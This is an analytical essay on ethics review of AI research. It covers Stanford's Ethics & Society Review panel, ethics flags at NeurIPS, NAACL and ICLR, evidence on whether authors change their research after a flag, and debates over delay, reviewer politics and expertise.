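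According to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), HAI then chooses the proposals it would like to fund and passes them to a panel of professors from departments such as computer science, history, medicine and sociology. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, though the researchers never see the rating. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must reply.

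Those researchers answer in writing or talk to one of the chairs, possibly more than once. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the two sides can't agree, HAI's leaders decide, so the panel can delay a grant but can't block it alone.

One large project proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those most likely to stay and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whether the tutors would replace teachers. The researchers promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system on diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity. The panel questioned a training objective while the team could still change it, as Agre and his successors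 wanted.

Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work. It first promised only to take privacy seriously, so the panel asked for specific design features. The team's reply covered data protection but not what might happen after someone commercialised the technology. It eventually agreed to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper. That might influence other researchers, but it commits the team only to what it writes in its papers.

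### What researchers said after the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 smaller "seed" proposals (29 per cent), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the seed projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned, but they suggested ways to reduce a risk on only six. A medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped in deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

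Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers with seed grants and got answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58 per cent said the ESR had influenced their project's design. Stanford's 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent fits 15 out of 26 answers, so a few projects apparently supplied more than one. Among people whose proposals the panel had sent back, the figure was 67 per cent, but this group was smaller.

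These percentages imply that roughly half of the researchers who had no exchange with the panel also reported an influence, though they had only written a one-page statement and read some comments. Writing the statement early may account for much of the influence, or people who have just received a grant may overstate it.

Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects give more detail.

| What the interviewee reported | Number |
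|---|---|
| A specific change to the project | 4 |
| Too early to name a change, but expected an influence | 6 |
| No change | 5 |
| A change would have been possible, but the data were already collected | 1 |

Bernstein and colleagues describe two of the four changes as significant. One team had planned to study well-being in buildings, but made privacy its leading research question after the panel reacted strongly. The researcher described the change more tentatively, saying "we might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy." Another interviewee changed how the project worked with local experts.

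This is self-reported evidence of changed plans. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure attitudes beforehand and that a few researchers had applied partly because of the ESR. They also didn't check whether the teams kept their promises, so a cosmetic commitment would look the same in the survey as a real one.

Later reports cover more projects but don't fill this gap. Stanford HAI (2024) counts over 160 proposals, more than 250 researchers and $67 million in grants. The risk of bias came up in 80 per cent of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent, and the exclusion of affected communities in 26 per cent. In the most encouraging case, a team wanted to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while writing their statement that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The team consulted policymakers, companies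 and other scientists, found existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily came back to the ESR for more help. This shows that the team stayed concerned about the risk, but the account doesn't describe how the finished tool differed.

The ESR review is still compulsory. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and lists the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria. Recipients must report their findings, impact, plans and publications at the end of the year. HAI could easily improve this report by also asking recipients which ESR commitments they kept.

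### Flags at conferences

Conference review comes much later, after the paper is written. A reviewer who sees an ethical problem ticks a box called an ethics flag. On ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the flag is optional and reviewers can indicate what kind of expert should look at the paper. NeurIPS has been able to reject papers on ethical grounds alone since 2021, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022).

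The conference has seldom used that power. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that their authors made changes, which they all did. Some ethics reviewers had asked for changes to the work, such as a different dataset or further experiments, but many only recommended that authors discuss the problem in the paper.

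Whether a paper received a flag depended heavily on who read it. NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13 per cent of the time. Where two specialist ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, they disagreed about whether it had a problem in 26 per cent of cases. Both saw a problem in 39 per cent, and neither did in 35 per cent.

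NAACL, a conference on language technology, had a similar experience in 2021, when it conditionally accepted seven papers, then admitted six and rejected one. Most of the conditions were requests to clarify or discuss how the authors had dealt with human subjects and websites' terms of service. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* concludes that a conference is the wrong place to make such judgements, because the study is finished by then. The chairs of the conference's ethics committee defend the process as education, but agree that nothing an author writes can fix data collected in violation of people's privacy.

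### Following flagged papers after rejection

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, by Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), is the first study to follow flagged papers from one submission to the next. It uses ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, because ICLR publishes all submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers. The researchers collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

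The team focused on the 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or whose authors had withdrawn them. The original reviewers no longer have influence over these papers, so later versions show what authors do when acceptance doesn't depend on satisfying those reviewers. The team searched for later versions by title, author and abstract, found 601 likely matches, and kept 446 after reading each pair. For each one, they identified the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and classified what had changed.

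| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a new discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |

In 83 per cent of cases, therefore, the authors did not change the research itself. In the other 17 per cent, some authors removed identifying details, added safety evaluations, obtained consent or changed how they released their data.

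The team also read the full review history of 25 papers. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. This is good evidence that some concessions are cosmetic, but the team chose the papers to cover different situations, so the sample can't show how common this is.

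Three of the 25 authors invited to an interview accepted. One said that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared peer review to a coin flip. The third had recruited 5,000 people for a new round of annotation, yet described the main criticism as "really about my presentation". That case shows how hard it is to tell from a revised paper why its author made the changes.

The 17 per cent does not measure the effect of flags, because the comparison is between two versions of the same paper, with no group of similar unflagged papers. Some authors would have added a safety test without a flag. Some flags were probably mistaken and deserved no response. If 35 per cent were mistaken, as the NeurIPS figures suggest is possible, and no mistaken flag led to changes, the 76 papers with real changes would make up 26 per cent of the valid cases.

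Selection could also bias the figure in either direction. The study found later versions of only 24 per cent of the rejected and withdrawn papers. Nishi and colleagues point out that the study misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. It also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors had the strongest incentive to make changes. The classification depends on the judgement of four researchers, who met to calibrate their labels but report no measure of agreement.

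Stanford's 58 per cent counts any influence that researchers said they felt, while ICLR's 17 per cent counts changes that outsiders could find in response to one particular concern. The timing of early review makes an advantage plausible, but the two figures are too different to support the conclusion that it works three times as well.

### Testing the system separately from the text

A conference could run a much better test. Ethics reviewers would read every submission on a risky subject, such as face recognition, and write down their concerns. The organisers would send all authors any urgent concerns straight away. They would send the remaining concerns to a randomly chosen half of the authors at the same time, and to the other half when the study ended. A year later, they would collect the latest paper, code, data and model from both groups.

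One group of judges would read only what each paper said about ethics. A second group, who hadn't seen the paper, would test the system for the fault the reviewers had described. For an AI tutor, the first group might find a thoughtful passage about struggling students, while the second would measure how much the software helped those students. If authors who received the reviewers' concerns did better only with the first group, the review would have improved what they wrote about ethics but not their systems.

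If, for example, 10 per cent of authors fix such a fault without prompting and 17 per cent do so after a review, the study would need about 370 papers in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Stanford's seed programme would need decades to supply that many, whereas ICLR had 1,100 flagged papers in 2026 alone.

### Delay, politics and expertise

The simplest objection is that review takes time. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that it can delay decisions and overburden the few people qualified to do it. One engineer at Stanford said the last round of replies felt like "busy work", since the panel's questions were never going to change the design. Sorting proposals first would help. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's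 Horizon 2020 research programme did this on a large scale. Every applicant filled in a checklist, outside experts screened proposals that were in line for funding, and only serious or complex cases got a full assessment. Bernstein and colleagues think a first check by staff could roughly halve the number of proposals their professors have to read.

A more serious worry is that reviewers will impose their own politics. At least one member of Stanford's panel wanted to veto several projects, and some engineers feared that funders would start to weigh scientific merit against a score for social good. Bernstein and colleagues reply that a panel drawn from many departments and working from published principles will be more legitimate. This arrangement limits any one person's influence, but all the panellists work at the same rich university. Bernstein and colleagues call the panel's lack of community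 members an obvious limitation.

The NAACL committee was broader, with 38 reviewers from 22 countries, though only four worked in Africa. To protect its members from reprisals, it never gave them papers from their own country. A reviewer in Kenya could still assess an American paper about Kenyans, the situation that most concerns decolonial writers. Standards also differ between countries. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) explains that the chairs didn't require IRB approval because access to such boards varies so much. One of the chairs was William Isaac, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*.

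Reviewers' expertise is uneven too. In 2021, some technical reviewers at NeurIPS flagged papers because the results were badly presented. In 2022, 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no category of concern, and the chairs found no apparent problem in 103 of those. Reviewers should at least have to explain why they flag a paper. NeurIPS has recruited more specialists since 2021, when it had 105. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (Chen, Mackey and Poland, 2023) reports 396.

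NAACL's organisers would prefer to leave most ethics review to IRBs and university lawyers. That is reasonable for consent and data collection, but federal rules exclude some social consequences from what American IRBs can review. Talking with researchers can correct a reviewer's ignorance. When Stanford's panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its results with nearby Indigenous communities, a researcher explained that living near an ice sheet didn't make the findings more relevant to those communities, and the panel accepted this.

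### Moving to a venue without review

Researchers who dislike an ethics review can take their work elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers can still seek other funding, but this also lets a team with a harmful project avoid the panel. Authors can escape a concern raised at one conference by submitting to another, even one with ethics review, because the new reviewers will probably miss it.

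Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then examine the concern without telling the paper's other reviewers the earlier verdict or scores. This protects authors from some of the stigma of a mistaken flag, but it depends on honest disclosure and on other conferences taking part. It would not affect a company that never submits the work to a conference.

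Ethics review would be harder for researchers to avoid if a national funder required it. A 2022 American law requires the National Science Foundation to include ethical and social considerations when it judges grant proposals, and Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics* (2024) describes the agency's request for advice on how to do this. As more funders adopt such a rule, the ESR's reply about academic freedom becomes weaker, and it matters more who sits on the panels.
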